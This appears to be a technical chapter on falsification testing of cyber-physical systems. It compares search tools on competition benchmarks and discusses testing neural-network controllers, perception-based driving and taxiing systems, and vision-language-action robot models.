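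If each simulation takes minutes or hours, the number of simulations matters more than the time spent choosing inputs. FReaK has the strongest record in this situation. In the 2025 competition, with fixed-format inputs, it found violations of all ten transmission requirements in every run, and nine of them took fewer than 25 simulations on average. A language model is also worth trying if the signals have informative names, because generating a few candidate inputs takes little time compared with hours of simulation.

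**Many input values.** The line of cars has 40 input values in the fixed format, 20 each for the throttle and the brake. On CC4, Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimisation succeeded in one run, while CRLFal and ForeSee each succeeded in eight. CRLFal learns a rule for choosing the next input from the current outputs, so a longer input signal does not give it more numbers to choose at once. Ψ-TaLiRo's shared budget makes this comparison a little unfair, but Bayesian optimisation is known to work poorly with so many values. Before changing the search method, the engineer should check whether fewer control points would be enough.

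When signals have different scales, normalising them is the easiest remedy. ForeSee, which was designed for this problem, uses stepped inputs. On AT6a, AT6b and AT6c, random sampling with stepped inputs needed 1.4 to 2.2 times as many simulations as ForeSee, though ForeSee looks no better than random sampling with smooth inputs. CRLFal needed fewer simulations than ForeSee, averaging 34, 53 and 35 respectively.

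**Discrete outputs.** A gear number makes the score flat, which gives a search that follows the score little guidance. Letting the inputs jump makes AT51 and AT54 much easier for random sampling, and in the 2026 fixed-format results every tool needed at least roughly half as many simulations as random sampling on both. A better search can also help a lot. In the free format, random sampling violated AT54 in only three runs out of ten, while FReaK, which searches a surrogate, violated it in every run in 2025, after 2.4 simulations on average. ARIsTEO's surrogate helped on AT52 in the fixed format, where it needed 8.5 simulations and random sampling needed 74. Its linear model can predict fractional gears, so the predicted score may slope where the real one is flat.

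**When a system has several requirements**, each simulation should be checked against all of them. Ψ-TaLiRo's ConBO-LS does this by searching for a violation of any requirement, dropping each one once it finds a violation, and continuing with the rest. On the transmission, it found violations of seven of the ten requirements in every run. Random sampling can also share simulations across requirements, because it chooses inputs without using any score. It found violations of nine of the ten in every run within 1,500 simulations, so one shared set of 1,500 random inputs would probably have violated nearly all of those nine. ConBO-LS's advantage was on AT1, for which it found a violation in half its runs.

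FalCAuN suits an engineer who has one vague requirement and wants to try several formulas for it. In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (2020), Masaki Waga points out that the state machine FalCAuN learns for one formula can save simulations on the next. If the search fails, the machine might also help explain why. But FalCAuN needs control points spaced no further apart than the shortest time limit in the formula. AFC27 has a limit of 0.05 seconds, so a 50-second run would need about a thousand control points.

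## Testing a neural-network controller

A falsification tool treats the system as a black box, so it can test a learned controller without modification. But the tester knows less beforehand about a system with a learned controller.

An engineer can read a hand-written control law and look for weak points. From the transmission's shift thresholds, for example, an engineer might guess that a sudden change in throttle could reverse a gear change. It is not possible to get such hints from a list of network weights. Khandait and colleagues report that for the competition's steam condenser, which has a neural-network controller, ATheNA's hand-written score rewards large swings in the steam flow near the end of the run. The score is sensible for the condenser but uses no knowledge of the network, and ATheNA did not find a violation.

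A network's behaviour is also unconstrained outside its training data. A simple proportional controller doubles its correction when the error doubles, however large the error is. But if a network learned cruise control behind a car that never braked harder than 2 m/s², its training does not determine what it does when that car brakes at 3 m/s². Manganaris and colleagues list poor performance in unfamiliar situations among the known weaknesses of learned robot controllers, and Lyu, Li and colleagues warn that neural controllers can make unexpected wrong decisions. Many searches try extreme inputs early, so they soon reach such situations if the permitted input range is wider than the training range. Comparing the two ranges before testing is useful because a violation outside the training range may only mean that the network needs more data.

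The training reward also differs from the requirement. The cruise-control reward that Song and colleagues used penalises unsafe gaps and gives points for driving near the set speed. If a controller loses 10 points for each unsafe second and earns 1 for each second at the set speed, then spending one second too close to the car in front gives it a net gain of 10 points if this adds 20 seconds at the set speed. Training would favour this behaviour, although it violates the requirement that the gap always be safe.

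Finally, every retraining changes the weights and so produces a new system to test.

### The first systematic comparison

Song and colleagues were the first to test systematically how well falsification works on learned controllers. They collected nine Simulink models of 56 to 919 blocks each: cruise control, lane keeping, automatic parking, a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, Toyota's fuel controller, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each came with a conventional controller. Five used model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts how the system will behave over a short period and picks the best command. The other four were mainly variants of the PID controller, which reacts to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's trend.

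They then trained replacements with reinforcement learning, tried various algorithms, settings and rewards, and kept the best. Their falsification experiment covers 23 learned controllers, each named after its training algorithm, such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) or DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient).

The experiment tested the hard safety requirement of each system with four search methods. The Breach tool provided CMA-ES and a version of Nelder–Mead, and S-TaLiRo provided simulated annealing and SOAR (stochastic optimisation with adaptive restart). Each method had 30 trials per controller and at most 300 simulations per trial. For some of the cases, the table shows how many trials found a violation.

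| System and controller | Nelder–Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor, conventional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Reactor, each of three learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, conventional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel control, PPO | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel control, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping, conventional | 30 | 27 | 24 | 30 |
| Lane keeping, PPO | 30 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
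| Lane keeping, DDPG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, conventional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, each of two learned | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Song and colleagues intended to test only controllers that had met the requirement in 100 random simulations, but they also included some that had not. One was the conventional condenser controller, which lets the pressure overshoot. All four methods found a violation in their first simulation in every trial, both for this controller and for the two learned parking controllers. We can learn little about the searches from these results, because almost any input would have caused a violation.

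### Does falsification fall short?

Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods "fall short" on learned controllers. They point out that every method failed to find a violation in at least one controller where another method found one. That is a good reason to use more than one method, but the problem isn't specific to neural networks. For example, Nelder–Mead missed the violations in the conventional fuel controller, and CMA-ES missed those in the conventional wind-turbine controller.

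The other evidence is the number of controllers for which no method found a violation: 12 of the 23 learned ones, but only one of the nine conventional ones. However, finding no violation can mean either that the search was too weak or that the controller has none.

On the PPO fuel controller, S-TaLiRo's two methods found no violations in 60 trials, while Breach's Nelder–Mead found one in all 30 of its trials, after 6.8 simulations on average. The zeros therefore clearly came from weak searches. Violations found this quickly probably lie at or near a corner of the input space, where Breach's Nelder–Mead usually starts. On the conventional fuel controller, only S-TaLiRo's methods found violations. The difference may therefore depend as much on how each tool sets up its inputs and starting points as on the search algorithms.

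The four methods together ran 36,000 simulations of the reactor with each learned controller and found no violations. The published results don't show whether violations are too rare for these methods to find or the learned controllers are safer than the conventional one.

Two other results make it somewhat more plausible that the controller is sound. In lane keeping, all four methods found violations for the conventional controller and three of the four learned ones in most or all of their trials, but none found a violation for the DDPG controller. The plant, the requirement and the searches were the same, so it seems likely that the DDPG controller is better, or at least that its violations are much rarer.

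The second result comes from hybrid controllers, which combine a conventional and a learned controller. When a hybrid switched at random between the two every second, the four methods found violations of the reactor's requirement in 90 of 120 trials. They can evidently find violations in this reactor when these are common enough, but whether they would find a rare one remains open.

A better test would be to alter a learned reactor controller so that it gives a wrong command in a small, known set of situations, then run the same four searches. Finding no violations in the unaltered network would be stronger evidence that it is sound if the searches found the planted fault, and very weak evidence if they missed it. For a small enough network, a verification tool might be able to prove whether the controller is sound.

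Falsification was also clearly useful on several of the learned controllers. It found violations in 11 of them, often within a few simulations. The results fit at least as well with a second lesson from the *RQ2* page of the benchmark's website, that engineers urgently need better training methods for complex control tasks.

### Combining the two types of controller

Song and colleagues also asked whether a hybrid of the two controllers could be safer than either one alone. They tried switching between them at random, averaging their commands, and switching according to the situation. The last method might, for example, use the faster-recovering controller when the error is large and the more precise one when it is small.

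They recommend the situation-dependent hybrid, which did best in most of their comparisons. For cruise control, the four searches found violations in 13 of 120 trials with this hybrid, compared with 21 with the conventional controller. For the water tank, no search found a violation with any hybrid. But for the reactor, the searches found violations in 25 trials with the situation-dependent hybrid, only one with the averaging hybrid, and none with the learned controllers on their own. Adding the conventional controller there apparently reintroduced some of its violations.

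The timing of the switches also mattered. The reactor hybrid that switched at random every second failed in 90 trials, while one that switched every tenth of a second never failed. Because a hybrid has its own behaviour, testing its two controllers separately cannot replace testing the hybrid itself.

### The magnet and the condenser

The ARCH-COMP competition includes two neural-network controllers, one for a levitating magnet and one for a steam condenser. The magnet must settle quickly near a target position between 1 and 3. Its main requirement allows an error of 0.005 plus 3% of the target, which is 0.065 for a target of 2.

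The table shows the average number of simulations in successful runs, from Khandait and colleagues' results for 2026. Every tool with a result succeeded in all ten runs, except ARIsTEO in the free format, which succeeded in three.

| Tool | Free format | Fixed format |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 38.6 | 277.2 |
| ARIsTEO | 25.0 | 129.2 |
| ATheNA | 198.3 | 52.9 |
| ForeSee | 72.9 | 126.6 |
| GLLMPro | – | 158.2 |
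| Ψ-TaLiRo, ConBO-LS | 366.9 | 75.9 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo, Part-X | 15.2 | 145.8 |

In the free format, random sampling needed about half as many simulations as ForeSee and about a tenth as many as ConBO-LS, but in the fixed format it needed more than any other tool. The number of jumps in the target position probably explains the difference. The free format allows up to 13 jumps in a 40-second run, and the magnet can settle too slowly after any of them. The fixed format has three constant segments and therefore only two jumps. About one random input in 39 violated the requirement in the free format, compared with one in 277 in the fixed format, so a guided search could save more simulations there.

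Guidance can still help on the free-format problem. Part-X beat random sampling, and in 2025 FReaK needed only 2.0 simulations on average, as Khandait et al. report.

A slightly looser tolerance makes violations harder to find. If the allowed error is 0.005 plus 4% of the target, the tolerance at a target of 2 rises from 0.065 to 0.085. In 2026 tests with fixed-format inputs, GLLMPro, which uses a language model, still found a violation in all ten runs, after 170 simulations on average. ForeSee succeeded in five runs, ARIsTEO in four, ATheNA in one and ConBO-LS in none. GLLMPro's success is a little surprising because Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' language-model falsifier never found a violation of this requirement, but that tool used smooth inputs, a smaller model and at most 100 simulations per run.

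The condenser's network is recurrent, so it keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The steam flow can vary only between 3.99 and 4.01, and the pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 during the last five seconds of a 35-second run. In 2025 FReaK, which searches a linear surrogate of the whole system, found a violation in all ten free-format runs, after 45.1 simulations on average. None of the five tools that tried in 2026 found one, so the controller might have looked safe from that year's results alone.

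Several searches thus missed a confirmed violation in the condenser network. Song and colleagues also tested three other learned condenser controllers, and none of their four methods found a violation in any of them. FReaK's result doesn't show whether those controllers violate the requirement too, so running FReaK on them would be an obvious next test.

### Following slopes through the network

The searches described so far treat the network as a black box, although the engineer who trained it has all its weights. With the weights, a program can use the same kind of calculation as training to find exactly how the network's output changes when its input changes slightly.

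A falsifier needs to know how the whole run responds to the test input. Suppose the network π reads the state *x* and a target *r*, and the plant *f* turns the current state and the command into the next state:

*u*ₖ = π(*x*ₖ, *r*ₖ) and *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ)

A small change in the target at step *j* first alters the command at that step, and through it the next state. After that, the change passes from each state to the next according to the chain rule:

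∂*x*ₖ₊₁/∂*r*ⱼ = (∂*f*/∂*x* + ∂*f*/∂*u* · ∂π/∂*x*) · ∂*x*ₖ/∂*r*ⱼ

The first term in the brackets is the plant's own response, and the second is the controller's reaction to the changed state.

For example, let the plant be *x*ₖ₊₁ = 0.9*x*ₖ + 0.1*u*ₖ, and suppose that near the current state the network's command rises by 2 for each unit of target and falls by 2 for each unit of state. Raising the target by one unit for one step raises the next state by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Each later step multiplies the effect by 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, so it shrinks to 0.14 and then 0.098. If the critical time comes three steps after the change, this target affects the score about half as much as the last target before the critical time.

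The plant is usually the difficult part, because the formula also requires its derivatives. The tester must either have the plant's equations or approximate them, as Kötz and colleagues do with FalConN.

Slopes are also local, so they can lead the search into a local minimum. They vanish wherever the command has reached its limit, because a small change then has no effect. It therefore makes sense to combine them with a broader search. Ernst and colleagues (2020) report in *ARCH-COMP 2020* that S-TaLiRo did this for the condenser with free-form inputs. Simulated annealing searched the whole input space, and a local search based on optimal control improved the inputs it found. S-TaLiRo used SOAR alone for every other problem in that year's competition.

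### Neuron coverage over time

Testers can also use the weights to check how much of the network their tests have exercised. Software testers often measure the share of a program's lines or branches that their tests have executed, and since 2017 researchers have developed similar measures for neural networks. In the simplest one, a test covers a neuron if it pushes the neuron's output above a threshold, so tests that together cover 80 of 100 neurons have 80% coverage.

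This measure suits a network that classifies single images better than one that controls a machine. A controller that runs every tenth of a second produces 500 commands in a 50-second simulation, and many neurons will activate at some point in almost any run. *Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*, a short paper from 2021, therefore proposes measures based on whether a neuron activates at some time, whether it stays active for a given duration, and how its activation changes over time. For a neuron with activation *a* and threshold *h*, the first two are roughly the temporal logic formulas F(*a* > *h*) and F G[0,*d*] (*a* > *h*), where *d* is the duration.

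In preliminary experiments on adaptive cruise control, using this coverage to guide the search increased the falsification rate. *FalsifAI* developed this into a full falsification method with eight coverage measures and applied it to three control tasks with six requirements. The method prioritizes inputs that raise coverage, which widens the search, and still uses robustness to search for a violation. The wider search can help when robustness alone would keep it close to a local minimum.

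Researchers disagree about whether high coverage helps to find faults. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 89 studies in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* and found that these methods are based on the assumption that exploring more of a network's behaviour makes errors more likely to appear. They list the relationship between coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem.

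The case for coverage is that an untested pattern of activity could lead to commands no one has seen. But a neuron is quite different from a branch in a program. A programmer writes a branch to handle a particular case, so a branch that no test has executed points to an untested case. A single neuron usually contributes to many commands, and activating it once provides little evidence about whether those commands are safe. An input can also raise coverage just because it is unusual.

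We can conclude that neuron coverage itself helps only if a method that uses it outperforms a search that explores just as widely without using the network's internal activations. Otherwise, the improvement might come entirely from the additional exploration, which a tester could get more easily by restarting the search from scattered inputs.

### A cheaper stand-in for the network

Running the network can also be slow. In *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024), Shi, Yang and colleagues cite neural controllers that take 4 to 50 times as long to run as simple linear ones. Their tool, Synthify, first builds a short program that imitates the network. The program contains one or a few linear rules, such as "steer by −0.8 times the distance from the centre line, minus 0.3 times the heading angle". Synthify then uses simulated annealing to search for violations, running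 this program in place of the network.

The surrogates used by ARIsTEO and FReaK replace the whole system, but Synthify's program replaces only the controller. This avoids adding errors to the plant model, but it also limits the time saved. Suppose that at each step the network takes 10 milliseconds to run, the linear program takes 1 and the plant simulation takes 1. Replacing the network with the program cuts the total from 11 milliseconds to 2. If the plant simulation takes 100 milliseconds, the total falls only from 110 to 101, and the program is hardly worth building. The approach therefore suits systems with a large network and a plant that is quick to simulate.

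For falsification, the program mainly has to fail on inputs similar to those that make the network fail, so it doesn't have to control the system as well as the network does. Shi and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which simulated robots with linear controllers could stand up, even if they did not walk like robots with neural controllers. As with other surrogates, the tester should still check any violation on the real system.

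Synthify also handles systems with several requirements. In one of its test problems, a self-driving car must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2 metres of the centre line. If a search combines these requirements with "and", it may keep violating whichever one is easier and never test the other properly. Synthify instead targets one requirement at a time, usually the one that looks most promising but occasionally one picked at random so that the rest are also tested.

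Shi and colleagues compared Synthify with Ψ-TaLiRo on eight systems whose controllers came from reinforcement learning. With the same number of trials, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher on average, and its violations covered 137.7% more of the individual requirements. It completed the trials 5.6 times as fast and found a single violation 12.8 times as fast. Multiplying the gains in speed and success rate gives a factor of about 10, so the time saved seems to come mostly from faster simulations and less from better searching.

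### Testing reinforcement-learning agents

Most of the controllers in these experiments are reinforcement-learning agents, and their training software already calculates a total reward for every run. The search should still minimise robustness instead of reward, because robustness measures the requirement directly. A run can earn a low reward only because the car drove slowly, or a high reward despite containing one dangerous second. Using robustness requires no change to the agent.

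Some training algorithms, including PPO, usually produce an agent that chooses its actions partly at random. If this randomness stays on during testing, the same input can satisfy the requirement in one simulation and violate it in the next. The tester can turn it off by always using the agent's average command, if the final product will do the same. Otherwise, the tester needs to record the random numbers used in each run to make any counterexample reproducible.

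Agents trained for the same task can also behave very differently. In Song and colleagues' cruise-control tests, Nelder–Mead found a requirement violation in 25 of 30 trials for the controller trained with the TD3 algorithm, but in only one for the DDPG controller. On the water tank, the TD3 controller had a larger average error than the DDPG controller but was better at remaining in a steady state. A falsification result therefore applies to only one set of weights, and an engineer choosing among several trained agents should test each one.

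## Testing systems that rely on cameras and other learned perception

The controllers tested so far take a few numbers as input, such as a speed and a gap. Many automated vehicles and robots have to estimate those numbers, usually with a neural network, from camera images or from a lidar point cloud, which is a set of distances measured with laser pulses.

Testers search over a few properties of the scene, such as the time of day or the colour of a parked car, and use a simulator to render the images. They don't search over pixel values directly because a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million of them, compared with ten numbers in a candidate input for the transmission, and almost every combination is noise. Tiny changes to a real photograph can make a network misread it, but weather and traffic are unlikely to produce exactly those changes.

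No inequality on pixel values defines a car, so a requirement such as "report a car if there is a car" can't be written as a formula on the image alone. Simulation makes this easier because the simulator stores the true position of every object, and a formula can compare the network's output with those positions.

A wrong output from a perception network matters only if it makes the whole system fail. A network that misses a car in one image and detects it in the next may delay braking by a fraction of a second without causing a crash. The tester has to find the errors that do cause a crash.

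### Separating the network from the rest of the system

One approach is to first work out where the network's errors could matter, then look for errors only there. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) does this for an automatic emergency braking system. A simulated car approaches a stationary one. Radar measures the distance when it is below 30 metres. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and a classifier, a network that decides whether an image contains a car. The requirement is G(*d* > 0), where *d* is the distance between the two cars. The inputs are an initial speed of up to 40 mph, an initial distance of up to 60 metres, and the images.

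The method has five steps:

1. Replace the classifier with one that is always right, and find the combinations of speed and distance that avoid a crash. Any crash that remains is not the classifier's fault.
2. Do the same with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the combinations that are safe in step 1 but lead to a crash in step 2. The classifier's answers decide the outcome only in this region of uncertainty.
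4. Generate images that match this region and find some that the real network misclassifies. This requires running only the network, not the car.
5. Put the real network back and simulate the complete system with those images. If the car crashes, the result is a counterexample. If not, revise the region and repeat.

For step 4, Dreossi and colleagues described each image of a desert highway by three numbers between 0 and 1: the other car's sideways position, its distance, and the brightness. They ran 1,000 evenly spread combinations through two image networks, AlexNet and Inception-v3, and interpolated between the results to map where each network fails. On 300 new images, the map's predictions differed from the network's actual results 9% of the time for AlexNet and 17% for Inception-v3. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road but recognised those in either lane, perhaps because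 its training images included few cars in the middle.

The map led to several counterexamples. With an initial speed of 25 mph, an initial distance of 40 metres and a dim image of a car in the middle of the road, the robustness was −24.6, which means the simulated car drove through the obstacle. A run starting at 27 mph and 45 metres also ended in a crash, with a robustness of −23.9. Moving the other car to the side of the road in the image, with the same initial speed and distance, prevented the crash and raised the robustness to 9.1.

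Other errors were harmless, including one that looked like the kind of strange failure a tester would want to find. Inception-v3 missed a car in a single image surrounded by images it classified correctly, but the car was 4.9 metres away, where the system uses radar and ignores the classifier.

The method depends on cleanly separating the network from the rest of the system. Dreossi and colleagues had to specify by hand how distances in metres correspond to distances in the image, although a simulator that draws the images could supply this mapping. They also assumed that the radar was exact. Each of these counterexamples specifies a single picture, but a real camera would supply a stream of pictures in which the other car grows larger.

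Step 3 also assumes that a classifier that is sometimes wrong can't cause a violation that both extreme classifiers avoid. That is reasonable for crashes but not for every requirement. Suppose the car must not brake and release repeatedly. A perfect classifier makes it brake once, and one that never detects the obstacle doesn't make it brake at all. A classifier that alternates between detecting and missing the obstacle could make the car brake and release several times, but step 3 would discard this case because both extremes satisfy the requirement. Dreossi and colleagues mention a shorter version that skips the always-wrong classifier and searches everywhere that is safe with a perfect one. This would keep the case but enlarge the region to search.

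They also tested a car whose network detects cows on the road, this time without the two extreme classifiers. The network classified 95% of its validation images correctly. Varying the cow's sideways position, its rotation and the redness of the image revealed a cluster of misclassified images, and most of the simulations with such images ended in a collision. An accuracy of 95% is therefore weak evidence of safety if the remaining errors cluster in situations that the car may meet.

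The requirement was that the distance to the cow always be greater than zero. If the simulator computes an ordinary distance, which cannot be negative, a direct hit scores exactly 0, and a tool that only counts negative scores as violations will miss it. Requiring a small gap, such as 10 centimetres, gives a direct hit a negative score.

### Searching the complete driving system

Sim-ATAV, a framework from Arizona State University and Toyota, searches the closed loop directly. It deals with a different complication. Many properties of a street scene, such as a car's model and colour, are discrete, so a search cannot vary them gradually.

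In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) simulated a car on a street with parked cars and a pedestrian who steps out between them. A neural network detects cars and people in the camera images, and a simple controller brakes or steers away. Thirteen of the scene's properties are discrete, such as the colour of the pedestrian's trousers or the presence of fog, and three are continuous, including the pedestrian's speed. If each continuous property is limited to four values, there are about 31 billion combinations.

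Sim-ATAV starts with a covering array, a short list of tests that contains every combination of values for any two properties. For example, at least one test has a white car and a pedestrian in black trousers. The list covers all 2,562 such pairs in 47 tests. This approach suits image networks because their errors often depend on combinations of properties. In one example from a later paper on Sim-ATAV, the network detected a blue car but missed the same model of car when both it and the pedestrian's trousers were white. The network did detect a white car of another model.

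Sim-ATAV then takes the most promising of the 47 tests, keeps its discrete values and searches over the three continuous ones with simulated annealing. After 50 simulations it moves to the next most promising test, and it stops after 200 simulations in total.

Crashes were easy to find in this scene, so Tuncali and colleagues set the harder goal of finding glancing cases, in which the car only just hits something at very low speed or only just misses it. These cases lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, and a better controller could probably avoid the crash. The search minimised the absolute value of the robustness instead of the robustness itself. Over 20 trials, this search brought the robustness closer to zero on average than a covering array followed by random sampling, and random sampling alone did worst.

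### Requirements that connect perception to crashes

A plain "no collision" requirement causes trouble when the search also controls other road users. If another car can drive fast enough straight at the car under test, no controller can prevent a crash, and the falsifier will keep finding crashes of this kind. Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2019), in *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, therefore wrote requirements in signal temporal logic for perception as well. One is that the system must detect a visible object within a time *t*₁:

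G((visible ∧ ¬detected) → F[0,*t*₁] (detected ∨ ¬visible))

The last part excuses the system if the object disappears from view. Another requirement is that a perception fault must not lead to a crash. If "fault" means that the object is visible but the system has not detected it or has misjudged its position by too much, the formula is

G ¬(G[0,*t*₁] (fault ∧ ¬crash) ∧ F(*t*₁,*t*₂] crash)

A run violates this formula if a fault lasts for *t*₁ and a crash follows by *t*₂. A crash with a reckless driver whom the system detected correctly does not violate it.

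The tests used a scene with a jaywalking pedestrian, with the camera as the only sensor. A covering array supplied the first 195 tests, and simulated annealing then used up to 300 more simulations for each requirement.

| Requirement | Violations in the 195 tests | Further violations from annealing |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Visible objects detected in time | 65 | 8 |
| No crash after a perception fault | 67 | 12 |

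About a third of the covering array's tests were violations, so finding them in this scene did not require a sophisticated search. Every run that violates the third requirement contains a crash, so it also violates the first. Each requirement was violated 67 times, so all of the crashes in the covering array apparently followed a perception fault. That doesn't prove that the faults caused the crashes, as Tuncali and colleagues point out about the third requirement. A pedestrian who appears very late could cause both a late detection and an unavoidable crash.

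Two other scenes included lidar. In one, which also used radar, a car runs a red light while the car under test turns left. After 58 simulations, the search found a crash that followed a perception fault. The system had located the other car incorrectly, so it predicted no collision and braked too late. The other scene tested a comfort requirement, which forbids three brake releases with less than half a second between consecutive releases. After 232 simulations, the search found a run in which the car released its brakes three times within 0.4 seconds, although it was not on course for a collision.

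### A neural network that steers an aircraft along a runway

The most complete public case study is of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft. The tests used a flight simulator and VerifAI, a toolkit for systems with learned components (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019, *VERIFAI*).

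Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, wanted to start some runs up to 8 metres away from it, so they relaxed the requirement to

F[0,10] G(*e* ≤ 1.5)

where *e* is the distance from the centreline in metres. The aircraft has ten seconds to get close and must then stay there for the rest of the 30-second run. The tests varied six properties: the aircraft's position (two numbers) and direction, the type of cloud, the amount of rain, and the time of day.

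No guided search was necessary. In over 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met the requirement only 55.2% of the time, and it left the runway altogether in 9.1%. The interesting part was finding out why. Plotting the robustness against each property revealed several patterns:

- The system did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim.
- Between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, it steered the aircraft off the runway. Another runway crosses there and hides the markings.
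- On clear afternoons, its performance rose and fell from one hour to the next, although the images were bright.

Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the camera image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They reran the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the fluctuations disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than the plots, because only the shadows had changed.

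They also replayed the counterexamples with the true position and angle in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement every time, so the network's errors had caused the failures, not the steering controller. Dreossi and colleagues make a similar substitution with their perfect classifier, but they use it before the search to narrow it, rather than afterward to explain the failures. The same kind of replay would show whether the perception faults in Sim-ATAV's pedestrian scene caused the crashes.

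The next step was to train new networks on images from the simulator. The table shows how they did in similar tests. The first three new networks were trained from scratch on as many images as the original network, and the last three came from further training the network in the second row with 20% more images.

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
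| Random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random conditions, plus 20% more of the same | 85% | – |
| Random conditions, plus 20% from a learned distribution of failures | 82% | – |
| Random conditions, plus 20% from the intersection | 73% | – |

Most of the improvement came from more varied images, which also removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. Spreading the conditions evenly had little effect on the share of successful runs but greatly reduced the number of runway departures.

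The bottom rows suggest that adding images of the failures is an unreliable fix. The learned distribution described the failures well, putting about 79% of its runs between 1,400 and 1,600 metres, next to the intersection. Yet adding images from it helped less than adding ordinary images, and adding intersection images made the network clearly worse. The 86% network handled the intersection better but did worse on the rest of the runway than the networks trained on general images. Small differences between rows may be due to chance in training, but the drop from 82% to 73% is hard to explain that way.

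Fremont and colleagues acknowledge that a 14% failure rate is far too high for an aircraft, but TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing did not intend to use in service.

### Collision checks in full driving software

Many tests of driving software use no temporal logic. According to Corso and colleagues, a common score for collision avoidance is the miss distance, the smallest gap between two vehicles during a run. This distance is the robustness of a no-collision requirement, so a temporal logic formula is useful only when the requirement involves timing or several conditions. Examples are TaxiNet's requirement to reach the centreline within ten seconds and a requirement about crashes that follow a perception fault.

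Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, tested Baidu's Apollo driving software with a hand-made score. Their genetic algorithm minimised

total distance to other road users − length of the journey − 1,000 × number of accidents

The total includes the distance at every time step, so a pedestrian who walks beside the car for a long time at a safe distance can score better than one who nearly gets hit but is otherwise far away. Even so, the search found twice as many collisions as random testing with the same budget of 200 simulations of about ten seconds each.

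Despite the paper's title, these tests did not involve learned perception, because the simulator sent Apollo the true positions of pedestrians and vehicles. Changing the time of day or the colour of a pedestrian's clothes therefore could not make Apollo overlook anyone. The collisions reveal weaknesses in how Apollo plans and brakes when it has perfect information. Testing the cameras as well requires the simulator to draw realistic images and the software to process them, which slows each simulation.

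An end-to-end driving system has no such dividing line, because a single network turns camera images into steering and braking commands without a separate step that lists the objects on the road. Step 1 of the compositional method therefore has nothing to replace with a perfect version, and a requirement such as "detect visible objects within a second" has no output to refer to. The tester can still search over scenes and check what the car does, so Sim-ATAV's approach works for requirements about crashes and comfort. But failures are harder to diagnose, because there is no estimate to replace with the true value.

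### Robots that follow spoken or written instructions

The same is true of vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction, such as "pick up the carrot", and output a robot's movements. Researchers usually evaluate these models on a fixed or random set of scenes and report the success rate. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) instead searched for scenes in which four models fail.

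In a simulation, the robot had to pick up one of seven objects, such as an apple or a sponge. The search varied the object, its position and its orientation. A run passed if the robot grasped and lifted the object, and failed otherwise. The test used no temporal-logic formula and no margin.

Without a margin, the search needs another source of guidance. It trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict from the results so far how likely a new scene is to fail. In one version, each candidate scene gets the score

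α*p* + (1 − α)*d*

where *p* is the predicted chance of failure and *d* measures how different the scene is from all earlier tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search runs the candidate with the highest score. The weight α rises from 0 to 0.85 over the course of 200 tests. Suppose one candidate has *p* = 0.9 and *d* = 0.2, and another has *p* = 0.3 and *d* = 0.8. At test 50, α is 0.25, so they score 0.38 and 0.68 and the search tries the unfamiliar scene. At test 170, they score 0.80 and 0.38, and it tries the one that will probably fail.

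The table shows the share of tests that failed, averaged over ten repetitions. "Diverse" means choosing scenes only for being different from earlier ones, and "guided" is the best guided version for each model.

| Model | Random | Diverse | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π₀ | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

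Diversity alone made almost no difference, so the gain came from the predictions. The failures also exposed more than one weakness. For GR00T-N1.6, the failing runs covered 83% of the possible object positions with the best guided version and 78% with random testing. Guidance from a single decision tree sometimes concentrated the tests too much on one region.

A pass/fail score worked better here than in the transmission experiments, where it was nearly useless on the 120 mph limit, because failures are more common here. The random forest can start learning once it has one passing scene and one failing scene, which takes only a few tests when a third of random scenes fail. If one scene in 100,000 failed, the search would probably use up its test budget before finding a failure to learn from.

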